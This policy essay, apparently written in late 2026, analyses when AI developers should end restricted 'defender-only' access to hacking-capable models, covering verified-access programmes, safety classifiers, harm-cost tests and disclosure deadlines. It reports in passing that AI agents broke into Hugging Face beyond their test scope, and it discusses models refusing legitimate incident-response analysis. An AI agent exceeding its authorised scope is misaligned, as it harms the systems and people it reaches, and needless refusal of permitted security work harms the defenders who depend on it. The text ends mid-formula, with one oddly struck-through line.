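# Deciding when to end a defender-only period for AI cyber capabilities

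## What a defender-only period is, and how those of 2026 have gone

A defender-only period is the time when an AI developer offers a hacking capability to vetted defenders but not to the public. Defenders are the people who keep software and networks safe, including company security teams, maintainers of widely used code, operators of power grids and hospitals, and independent researchers who report flaws for a reward. The practice became prominent in April 2026, when Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at breaking into software to sell to the public and gave it to roughly fifty organisations instead. OpenAI and Google now run similar programmes.

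A defender-only period is meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic expected other developers to build equally capable models before long, some of them perhaps without safeguards, and wanted defenders to find and fix as many vulnerabilities as they could first. Because the head start is temporary, someone has to decide when it ends. A trigger is a condition, stated in advance, that ends the period once it is met. It could be as simple as a date or as demanding as evidence that software has become harder to attack.

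### Why the same skill serves attack and defence

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone make the software do what its makers never intended. Suppose a video player sets aside room in memory for a hundred numbers and never checks whether a file contains more. An attacker can build a file whose extra numbers spill into neighbouring memory and, in a bad case, let the attacker take over the machine. That file is an exploit, a working method of attack that uses the vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that removes the mistake. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about when someone finds or uses it, so no patch exists yet.

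A defender working on the video player reads the code, notices the missing check and needs to know whether it matters, since large programs contain plenty of harmless mistakes. The most convincing way to find out is to build the malicious file and see what it does. An attacker would go through the same steps in the same order, but would then keep the file instead of writing a patch. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) describes the same overlap for servers, whose defences researchers test by trying to break in. Security people call such a skill "dual use". A model that has it can help either side, and the wording of a request often doesn't reveal who is asking or who owns the target.

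Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme for Mythos Preview in April, reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of most servers, into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Anthropic reported that the model found nearly all of the flaws it identified without human steering. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported the same month that some security experts were less impressed, arguing that many flaws found by AI are neither new nor easy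 to exploit.

Someone who finds a zero-day and wants it fixed usually follows coordinated disclosure, which means telling the software's maker privately and publishing the flaw only after a fix or a deadline. Anthropic did this with the three examples above, and the maintainers had patched all three by the time of the announcement. For many unpatched flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the full description. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but Anthropic can use it later to prove that it had the details in April.

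A developer can also try to stop its model from helping attackers at all. It can train the model to refuse risky requests, or add a classifier, a separate AI system that detects those requests and stops the main model from answering them. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes the classifiers on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. A fast one scans every conversation for signs of an attack. On the Sol and Terra versions, a second classifier monitors the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it generates an answer. This second classifier can pause the answer midway and send it to a separate reasoning model, which releases or withholds it.

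Classifiers of this kind work only while the developer controls the service through which people use the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the classifiers, and the developer can neither monitor nor withdraw the downloaded copies.

### Three things called "release"

A reported "release" can mean any of three events, and mixing them up causes much confusion about whether a defender-only period is over.

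A general release lets any customer use the model without vetting, but with a deliberately incomplete block on cyber functions. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company's public models have safeguards that "block most cyber work". Under the terms in its October help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, any user could still review code for security, patch known problems and look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. A classifier might block someone who wanted to analyse malware or check that an exploit worked.

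Verified access means that a developer blocks fewer cyber requests from users whose identity and purpose it has checked. The developer can offer it through a special model, or through the public model with some safeguards removed.

A general release of the cyber capability would give any customer those same functions without vetting. It is the only one of these events that ends a defender-only period.

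OpenAI's own tests show how much the defender and public versions of a model can differ. In August it offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model built on the public GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, such as getting past a login or turning a limited account into an administrator's, while the public model responded to 1.5%. An intermediate version for defenders, with the system-level cyber guardrails removed, responded to just 2%. For these requests at least, those guardrails accounted for very little of the blocking, and most of the refusals must have come from the model's own training. Removing the guardrails from a public model would therefore fall well short of releasing its cyber capability.

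### The record since April

These are the main releases of 2026, sorted by what each one made available:

| Date | What the developer released | Who could use it | Kind of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and over 40 further organisations | Verified access |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber (OpenAI) | The highest tiers of a vetting programme | Verified access |
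| 2 June | Claude Mythos Preview, wider access | About 150 more organisations | Verified access |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | The public | General release of the model |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Partner organisations | Verified access |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber (OpenAI) | Approved customers for offensive-style testing | Verified access |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | The public | General release of the model |
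| September | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Vetted defenders first | Verified access |
| 6 October | Three-tier Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Approved organisations and individuals | Verified access |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | Selected approved customers | Verified access |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | The public | General release of the model |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Members of the Cyber Verification Program | Verified access |

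No row records a general release of the cyber capability.

### Anthropic: from fifty organisations to an application form

Anthropic started with a small group of organisations. The launch partners of Project Glasswing included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and the further organisations build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the work. It wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that it aimed eventually to offer ordinary users models of the same class, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

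On 2 June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to include organisations from more than 15 countries and from industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. The expanded group still had only about 200 organisations, though Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced cyber tools.

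A week later the company split its line in two, with Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for partners. On 2 June Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for general access to Mythos-level capabilities. The public release was probably consistent with that statement, because a public model could rely on blunt safeguards that block nearly everything resembling hacking. General access to the cyber capabilities would require safeguards that reliably block only the harmful part, which is much harder, and Anthropic had said that it found it hard to make safeguards both strong and precise. The US government was evidently not reassured and on 12 June ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models, but by October the public could use a successor, Fable 5.1.

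Anthropic meanwhile made Mythos 5 available to defenders in other ways. It put the model into Claude Security, its product for scanning code and suggesting patches, and said partners' defence tools would follow (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 21 August).

The largest change came on 6 October. Until then Anthropic had run Glasswing alongside a separate scheme that gave vetted security teams reduced safeguards on its lesser models, Opus and Sonnet. It now merged the two into one programme with three tiers, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Every tier includes the Mythos models, and what varies is how much the safeguards let through:

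- Defense Access covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real. Organisations and individuals can apply.
- Red Team Access adds exploit development and authorised penetration testing, meaning a staged break-in with the owner's consent. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users each.
- Specialized Access covers offensive testing of systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers, for up to 25 users per organisation. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government, and moved existing Glasswing members into this tier.

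The entry requirements at the lower end are modest. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* help page in early December, an independent researcher on a paid plan needs a government photo ID, perhaps a live selfie, and a description of their security work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. In April, by contrast, access went to a group of about fifty organisations. But the same researcher cannot apply for the tier that permits exploit development, and Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working). The number of people who can use a Mythos model has grown much faster than the number who can use all of its cyber functions, so a rule for ending the restriction has to specify which kind of access it covers.

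The November models are an unusually clear example of the arrangement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while users must apply for Mythos. The public therefore already has access to the model, but isn't allowed to use some of its capabilities.

### OpenAI and Google: wider access from the start

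OpenAI had opened a vetting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. A week after the Glasswing launch, it announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer refusals and some added skills, such as analysing a compiled program without its source code. OpenAI argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate for anyone to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Axios quoted Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, as saying that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". GPT-5.4-Cyber still went first to a limited set of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers, so OpenAI differed from Anthropic more in its stated principle than in the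 access it gave in the first weeks.

OpenAI followed with a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). On 22 June it released a more capable cyber model and, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), began to let approved security vendors use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in the products they sell. In August it split its defender programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends that most defenders start with Daybreak Blue, which gives them general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red gives access to the specially trained cyber models, for vulnerability research and for testing whether exploits work.

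GPT-6 Astra was a harder test of the arrangement. In early August OpenAI said it was delaying Astra because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. But on 3 September it released Astra to the public as its first model at the Critical level for cyber, the top grade in its scheme for rating dangerous capabilities. Under OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model counts as Critical if, with suitable tools and access, it can discover zero-days in a wide range of hardened targets and work out its own attacks on them, with no human directing it at every stage. The company paired the release with stronger protections against misuse and withheld the strongest cyber functions. Two months later it was still extending what it called early access to Astra for defensive security work, through Daybreak Blue.

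OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research, on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as staying within the scope researchers set, which has been a concern since July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reported that a select group of Daybreak Red customers got it first, with the rest of the tier to follow over the coming weeks. At the same time, OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer, a wider group than before but still a vetted one.

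OpenAI released Astra to the public with a Critical rating but kept GPT-5.6-Cyber behind vetting, even though it rated that model only High, one level lower. So the capability rating alone did not determine who got access; the safeguards around the model counted for at least as much. The gap in skill between the public and restricted models may also be small. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks, but according to Riley, the security lab Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber did better. If Irregular is right, the public model already has most of the skill, and the main difference is that the restricted model answers requests the public one refuses.

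Google has followed the same pattern. Shao reported that the company's Fairwind programme gives vetted defenders its frontier model Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails.

### No date and no threshold

Eight months after the Glasswing launch, anyone can use Fable 5.2 or Astra, but only users in a vetting programme can use the full cyber capability of either. Anthropic launched Glasswing in April, and OpenAI expanded Trusted Access for Cyber a week later. Neither set a date or a numerical threshold for ending the restriction. Anthropic came closest to a condition on 2 June, when it wrote that general access to Mythos-level capabilities would need "highly robust safeguards", but it gave no test that outsiders could use to tell when the safeguards were robust enough. News reports of the October and November launches describe wider vetted access and mention no point at which vetting would stop.

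Anthropic did give dates for other things. In April it promised a public report on Glasswing within 90 days. In June it predicted, without making any commitment, that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, a window that opened at the start of December. Members of the Defense tier have until 15 December to adopt stronger login security. On 8 October, when it launched a broader effort called the Cyber Mission, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Glasswing partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", without giving a figure for what would be sufficient.

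OpenAI may not regard its restriction as temporary. In April it wrote that broad access to safeguarded general models can coexist with tighter controls on riskier capabilities, and that models made more permissive for security work need more restrictive deployment. That reads like a standing arrangement. Anthropic's three tiers, which it has said will cover new models, could become one too. If a company does want its restriction to be temporary, the danger is that the trigger for ending it is never met and the restriction becomes permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Leaving the trigger unstated can lead to the same result, and makes it harder for outsiders to notice.

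## What the wait is for, and how to test any trigger against that purpose

Whoever sets the rule for ending a defender-only period first has to say what another month of it should achieve. The goal has to be work that someone can finish. For example, it could be for the maintainers of forty widely used programs to ship fixes for flaws they already know about, and for hospitals to install them. "Defenders need more time" isn't enough, because it will be as true in the twentieth month as in the first.

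In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner explains that defenders have limited time because a new capability is expensive to build the first time but soon gets much cheaper to copy. Often a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Keeping a fixed level of hacking skill away from attackers therefore means controlling more and more people, with less and less effect. Toner prefers to treat the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

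A defender-only period does little good if defenders don't use it. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares restricted access to a Covid lockdown, which gives people time to get vaccinated but doesn't cure the disease. China kept the virus out for two years, but its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and few of its elderly took them. As a result, many people died when the policy ended. A defender-only period could fail in the same way if few organisations patched their systems while it lasted.

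Restricting access keeps some attackers out while it lasts, and it gives defenders time to make a later release less harmful. The work of keeping attackers out is never complete, so a reason to end the restriction must be that defenders have done their work, that the restriction no longer keeps attackers out, or that it does more harm than it prevents.

### A simple test

A small calculation puts those reasons on one scale. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

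- h is the expected harm per month if the cyber capability were public.
- g is the expected harm per month if it stays restricted. This isn't zero, because attackers have other models, stolen access and their own skill.
- c is the monthly cost of the restriction, including attacks that defenders outside the programme fail to stop, lost research and other lost uses.

Another month of restriction is worthwhile only while the harm it prevents, h − g, is greater than its drawbacks, c.

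| Situation | h | g | h − g | c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 40 | 60 | 30 | Wait |
| A comparable open-weight model appears | 100 | 80 | 20 | 30 | Release |
| Patching makes public access less dangerous | 65 | 40 | 25 | 30 | Release |

In the second row, the world has become more dangerous, but the test still favours release because the restriction now prevents little of that danger. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theory paper on when to release AI models, uses a similar subtraction. In its model, the developer weighs how well defenders do in a race to patch each flaw before an attacker exploits it, then subtracts the benefits forgone by delaying release.

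The triggers affect different terms. Parity, meaning that an open-weight model matches the restricted one on a named set of cyber tasks, raises g. A smaller backlog of unfixed flaws and software that is harder to exploit both lower h. Better safeguards also lower h, as long as they allow legitimate security work; if they block that work too, the developer hasn't released the capability. An end date limits the total cost without changing g or h. At 30 a month, a six-month limit caps the total at 180.

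The third row of the table, with h at 65 and g at 40, assumes that the patches mostly close flaws attackers couldn't have found without the restricted model. But patching usually lowers g as well as h, because a patch protects against every attacker who would have used the flaw, including those with other models. If patching cuts both by 35%, h falls to 65 and g to 26. The difference is then 39, which is still too large to justify release under the test. With these numbers, patching that cuts both by the same percentage has to remove more than half of the harm before release makes sense. Safeguards lower h without lowering g, because they apply only to the developer's own model.

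### How large the terms might be

Much of the disagreement about these programmes is about h. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted Anthropic's case for caution. He cited the company's own comparison, in which an earlier model turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

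In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) revisited his claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. He had reasoned that the open-weight GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Mythos, and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. By the end of October, after a burst of critical vulnerability disclosures, he largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He also noted that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Researchers at Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from Firefox users, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit it. If h is 60 instead of 100, the test result is to release on the first day.

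The difference between h and g also depends on which attackers the restriction delays. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models each group of attackers separately. A well-resourced attacker can steal a model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign alternative. The paper assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year, so the chance that a group still lacks one after t years is e^(−λt), which is also the share of the capability that a release would newly give it. Attackers who need six months on average (λ = 2) have about an 86% chance of having a substitute after a year, so release adds only about 14% of the capability. For opportunists who would never look for a substitute, λ is near zero and release adds almost all of the capability. On this view, most of h − g comes from low-skilled attackers, and a restriction meant to stop foreign intelligence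 services may have little effect.

Commey's formula for the head start itself is more useful still. Approved defenders gain one only if they deploy protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of that is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

If defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, a one-year window succeeds 11% of the time, and an endless one would barely do better. Commey's baseline values put defenders at about five months and attackers at about a year. With those values, the formula gives roughly 60% for a six-month window, 70% for a full year, and no more than 72% for any window. These times are assumptions, and the formula describes a single typical deployment, but it shows why extending a restriction is a poor substitute for patching faster.

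The best-documented example of c comes from July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's response team first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions with frontier models from commercial providers. According to Commey, the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines. In *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's security research group Talos, David Bianco (2026) argues that the switch delayed the response and that most organisations couldn't have made it at all. The case shows that c is real, but nobody has published how long the delay was or how often such refusals happen, so we can't tell from it how large c is.

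The wait also hinders research. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Glasswing, outside researchers could work only with public models. This also makes it harder to check a developer's claims about how dangerous its model is, and those claims are the main evidence for h.

How a developer restricts a model can greatly change c. When the public couldn't use Mythos Preview at all, c included the loss of every ordinary use. Now that developers block only the cyber functions, c is smaller, and every defender who gains verified access lowers it further. Suppose c falls from 30 to 10. Then even if an open-weight model has raised g to 80, the difference of 20 still exceeds c, so the developer should keep waiting under the test. Wide verified access can thus make c so small that the test is never met and the restriction never ends. That may be the right result,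 but a developer that wants it should say so and stop calling the restriction temporary.

### What the test leaves out

The test covers one month at a time, but some effects last longer. Release would help defenders who were shut out, and the flaws they fixed would stay fixed, protecting other people for years. The value of c for a single month leaves out most of that benefit, as well as the lasting value of what approved defenders fix during the wait. Counting these lasting benefits could favour either restriction or release, depending on whether a few well-placed organisations with early access would fix more than a much larger number working after a release that attackers can use too.

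Release can also be hard to undo. A developer can switch off functions on a model it hosts, but it can't take back the exploits that attackers have already built with them. Releasing too early may therefore do permanent harm, whereas waiting a month too long loses only that month, so it is reasonable to require a margin before release. The difference between 25 and 30 in the third row of the table is a small margin for a step that nobody can fully reverse.

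Finally, adding up harms hides who suffers them. A hospital's patients have no say in when a developer releases a model, and neither does an independent researcher whose application the developer rejects. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that government limits on release burden companies and members of the public who did nothing wrong, to stop a few who might. The objection has some force against a developer's own restriction too, although a company choosing what to sell is much milder than a government ban. But early release shifts the burden onto other people who had no choice, mostly those who depend on badly defended systems.

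### Narrow or wide access

Anthropic began with a small group because a fix by the maker of an operating system or a browser protects everyone who uses it. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching them. More people finding flaws would only have added to the backlog, which strengthens the case for starting small. A small group is also easier to secure. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and every additional account is another that an attacker could steal. In the test's terms, a narrow programme keeps g low but leaves c high.

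OpenAI weighs these the other way. Its action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), argues that criminals already get real help from mid-tier models and won't wait for defenders to catch up. In effect, it argues that g is high whatever OpenAI does. The plan proposes "controlled acceleration", which means stronger vetting and monitoring for more powerful functions, and help for small hospitals and water utilities through the security firms that serve them. If misuse rises, OpenAI can cut quotas, demand fresh identity checks or remove access. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) adds that a wider programme lets more organisations report results that others can reproduce. However, OpenAI would have more people to vet and monitor, and it has acknowledged that it may see less of what users do when they reach its models through other companies' platforms. Even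 so, Anthropic had moved a long way towards OpenAI's position by October.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had worked out a more general scheme a year before Glasswing. Its report *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls the idea "differential access", which means shaping who gets an AI cyber capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. It describes three approaches:

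- Promote access, for lower-risk capabilities. The developer opens them to everyone, or pushes defenders to adopt them through incentives and early-access schemes.
- Manage access, for medium-risk and some higher-risk capabilities. Makers of major operating systems might get nearly everything, while a vetted researcher could build an exploit to prove that a flaw is real but couldn't plan an attack on a named target.
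- Deny by default, for the highest-risk capabilities, such as those that would let a poorly funded hacker operate like a state. Only a few defenders get access, under close monitoring.

To choose between them, a developer also considers how important each defender is and how securely it can handle the tool. The report suggests using the UK AI Security Institute's scale of cyber skill, which runs from 0 (none) to 6 (a well-resourced state), as a rough measure of risk, and going by a model's highest score in any area. One of its example schemes, a "rapid response force" of major software suppliers, closely resembles Glasswing. The report acknowledges that tight restriction may leave defenders behind attackers who have similar tools, which it calls "offensive overhang", and may let well-funded organisations pull further ahead of the rest.

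*Asymmetry by Design* also contains two possible reasons to loosen a restriction. Developers may prefer to promote a capability once open models match it, and more defenders could gain access as existing vulnerabilities are fixed. These are early versions of the parity and backlog triggers, though the report sets no threshold for either.

Critics of narrow programmes think such programmes protect the wrong people. Even the Linux Foundation, a launch partner, warns in *Introducing Project Glasswing* against leaving the best tools to "the few with the cash and the headcount". The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, wants cyber capabilities widely available on hosted models, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers and can check their own software before anyone attacks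 it. Attackers, in his view, have open-weight models and little reason to use a service where specialists are watching them. If he is right, h is barely larger than g. His case depends heavily on monitoring that can identify attackers among unvetted customers, and on defenders moving fast once they have the tools.

Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as badly defended, and think Glasswing is important but insufficient for them. Ee and Kraprayoon similarly complain that neither company has a concrete plan for turning access into protection where it is most needed. They want governments to pay for tools that work inside a hospital or a water utility, and for engineers to install them. This seems right, and it weakens the case for early release as well as the case for a narrow programme. A rural hospital with no security staff gains little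 directly when a model becomes public, but the people attacking it may gain a lot. Skilled defenders whom the developer hasn't approved lose the most from restriction, and wider verified access can reach many of them without a general release.

### Four questions for any trigger

No one can measure h, g or c directly. Commey lists six quantities that remain unmeasured, including how long capable attackers need to find a substitute and how much harm would come from attackers who could not act without a public release. A trigger is therefore an observable stand-in that should happen at about the time h − g falls below c. Four questions show whether a trigger is a good one.

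A trigger should track the purpose of the wait, so that when it fires, the restriction no longer does more good than harm. A count of flaws found is a poor trigger because it can rise sharply while every machine stays unpatched. Commey suggests tying the period to tested patches, protected systems and support for organisations that couldn't otherwise ship fixes, all of which are closer to actual protection.

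One test of a trigger is whether an outsider can check that it has been met. The developer usually holds the best evidence, and so far it has also decided who may test the model. If only the developer can tell whether the trigger has been met, the public has a promise it cannot enforce. Commey argues that without records of who got access and how soon they deployed protection, nobody can tell a real head start from privileged access that protected no one.

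A trigger is safer when the people who measure it don't profit from the result, so testing one should also include asking who would gain by manipulating it. Restricted access can bring a developer revenue, usage data and dependent customers whether or not it makes anyone safer, so Commey expects some developers to restrict for too long. He also describes the opposite temptation, which is to release too early in order to win users while others bear the harm from misuse. Approved security vendors benefit from a longer restriction too, because their products have an advantage while their rivals lack access.

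The last question is whether the trigger might never be met. A threshold may be out of reach from the start, or each new model may find flaws as fast as maintainers fix the old ones. The usual response to a missed target is to extend the restriction, which rewards the delay. Commey instead proposes reviewing the release decision when promised fixes are not deployed, or after events such as new foreign open-weight models or a sharp fall in the cost of running AI.

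## Ending on a fixed date

The simplest trigger is a time limit. A developer announces that vetted defenders will have a cyber capability to themselves for, say, 180 days, and that any customer can use it afterwards. Anyone can check whether the time is up. The hard part is deciding beforehand when the period starts, how long it lasts, and what happens at the end if nobody acts.

### Setting the clock

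A fixed period could start when the developer finishes training the model, when it gives the first outside partner access, or when it tells the public. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April but wrote that many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. A 90-day period would have ended on 6 July if counted from the announcement, and several weeks earlier if counted from the first partner's access.

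The period should probably start on the day the first partner gets access to the model. The defenders' head start begins then, and the partner has its own record of the date. Only the developer knows when training finished, and no outside defender can use the model at that stage. The announcement date is easier to check, but a developer could delay the announcement while a few favoured partners worked in private.

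When the fixed date arrives, the restriction can either lapse unless someone extends it, or continue until someone lifts it. In the second case, the date only sets when people meet to discuss lifting it. Before a lapse, the developer has to build and test a public version that answers cyber requests. If it starts that work in the last week, it can credibly cite unfinished testing as a reason to miss the date.

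### The disclosure deadline as a model

Security researchers have long set deadlines for disclosing software flaws. Under the convention Anthropic described in May, a researcher publishes a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. The researcher publishes at 90 days even if the software's maker has done nothing, which pressures the maker to fix the flaw before then.

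The longest public record comes from Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for zero-days. Its researchers had previously spent over a decade letting software makers choose the timing. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to the policy page that Project Zero (2019) last updated in July 2025. Under the 90-day limit, the team recorded these results for flaws reported since February 2015, when it began allowing makers up to 14 extra days if they promised a fix within that time:

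| Outcome | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed within 90 days | 1,629 | 85% |
| Fixed in the 14-day grace period | 238 | 12% |
| Published without a patch | 60 | 3% |

Google made exceptions for only 10 of about 2,100 flaws. The longest extension, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, which were unusually hard to fix because they were flaws in processors.

These figures don't show how much of the speed came from the deadline, because there is no comparison group. Project Zero reports that one maker responded 40% faster over seven years, but acknowledges that some makers prioritize its reports over other people's. A fix in this table also means only that a patch was available, and users might not have installed it.

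The record also comes from a time of far fewer reports. Project Zero had recorded about 2,100 flaws after more than a decade, whereas Anthropic's disclosure dashboard listed 5,087 flaws reported to open-source maintainers by 2 November 2026, all found within the previous year. When Project Zero changed its rules on 13 November, Silvanovich (2026) explained in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year.

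Under the new rules, Project Zero publishes each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the maker has fixed it. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. The team has dropped the grace period and the 30 days it used to wait after a patch before publishing details. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so keeping the details private for another month gives users a false sense of secrecy.

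Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that the company would cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest, for reports made from 1 January 2027. Anthropic kept a wait after each patch but shortened it from 45 days to 30. Both organisations cut their deadlines because someone else is now more likely to find the same flaw during the wait. The same reasoning applies to a defender-only period, which protects less as other models catch up.

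### Why a deadline might speed up fixes

The economists Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modeled when to disclose software flaws in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, a public body chooses a protected period, during which it keeps a flaw secret, and the software's maker then decides when to release a patch. The maker usually takes longer than is best for society, because its customers bear much of the harm from attacks.

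As an invented example, suppose that patching a month sooner would cost the maker 10 and save its customers 20, and that the maker bears a quarter of its customers' losses. The maker would save only 5, so it waits. If publication of the flaw would raise the customers' losses for that month to 60, the maker's share would be 15, which is more than the cost of patching sooner, so it hurries. But if it still misses the deadline, the customers suffer the larger loss. The best protected period is therefore short enough to put pressure on the maker but long enough that it can usually finish. Arora, Telang and Xu also found that allowing more time doesn't always produce a better patch, and that the period can be shorter when users have another way to protect themselves.

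The main evidence on software makers' behaviour is from the early 2000s. Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Telang and Yubao Yang, in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), compared flaws before and after public disclosure. They estimated that disclosure made a maker that hadn't yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. This effect is large, but a deadline works mostly through the threat of disclosure, which may be weaker than disclosure itself.

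Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) is a later analysis of data from the same research, with less clear results. In the raw figures for 2001 to 2003, publicly disclosed flaws took longer to patch than privately reported ones, probably because researchers reported the most dangerous flaws privately and makers fixed those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the post estimates that private reports took 35% longer to patch, or 63% longer in a revised model.

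I̶t is doubtful that the post's statistics support this conclusion.

The post uses a Cox model, in which a factor with a positive coefficient makes the patch arrive sooner. The 35% comes from a positive coefficient for private reporting, so unless the post has mislabelled that variable, its results point the other way. Neither percentage is reliable enough to use as an effect size, including when setting a deadline.

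Other pressures can also affect how quickly makers patch. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) found that the time a maker takes to patch depends partly on which other companies share the flaw, even companies in different markets. One plausible reason is that the first company to patch reveals the flaw to attackers, who can then attack the others. *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) found that makers also patch faster under legislative pressure.

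This is fairly good evidence that outside pressure speeds up patching, but the comparison with a defender-only period is imperfect. Project Zero imposes its deadline on other companies, while an AI developer would be imposing one on itself. A missed deadline would also do more harm in the AI case. Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers, because each is usually only one part of a working attack and the rest takes skill and money. Releasing a model that can build the whole attack would remove much of that protection for all software on the same day.

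### How long should it run?

A patch protects a machine only once someone installs it. Suppose that the number of unpatched machines halves every N days after a patch comes out. The share still exposed after t days is then

2^(−t/N).

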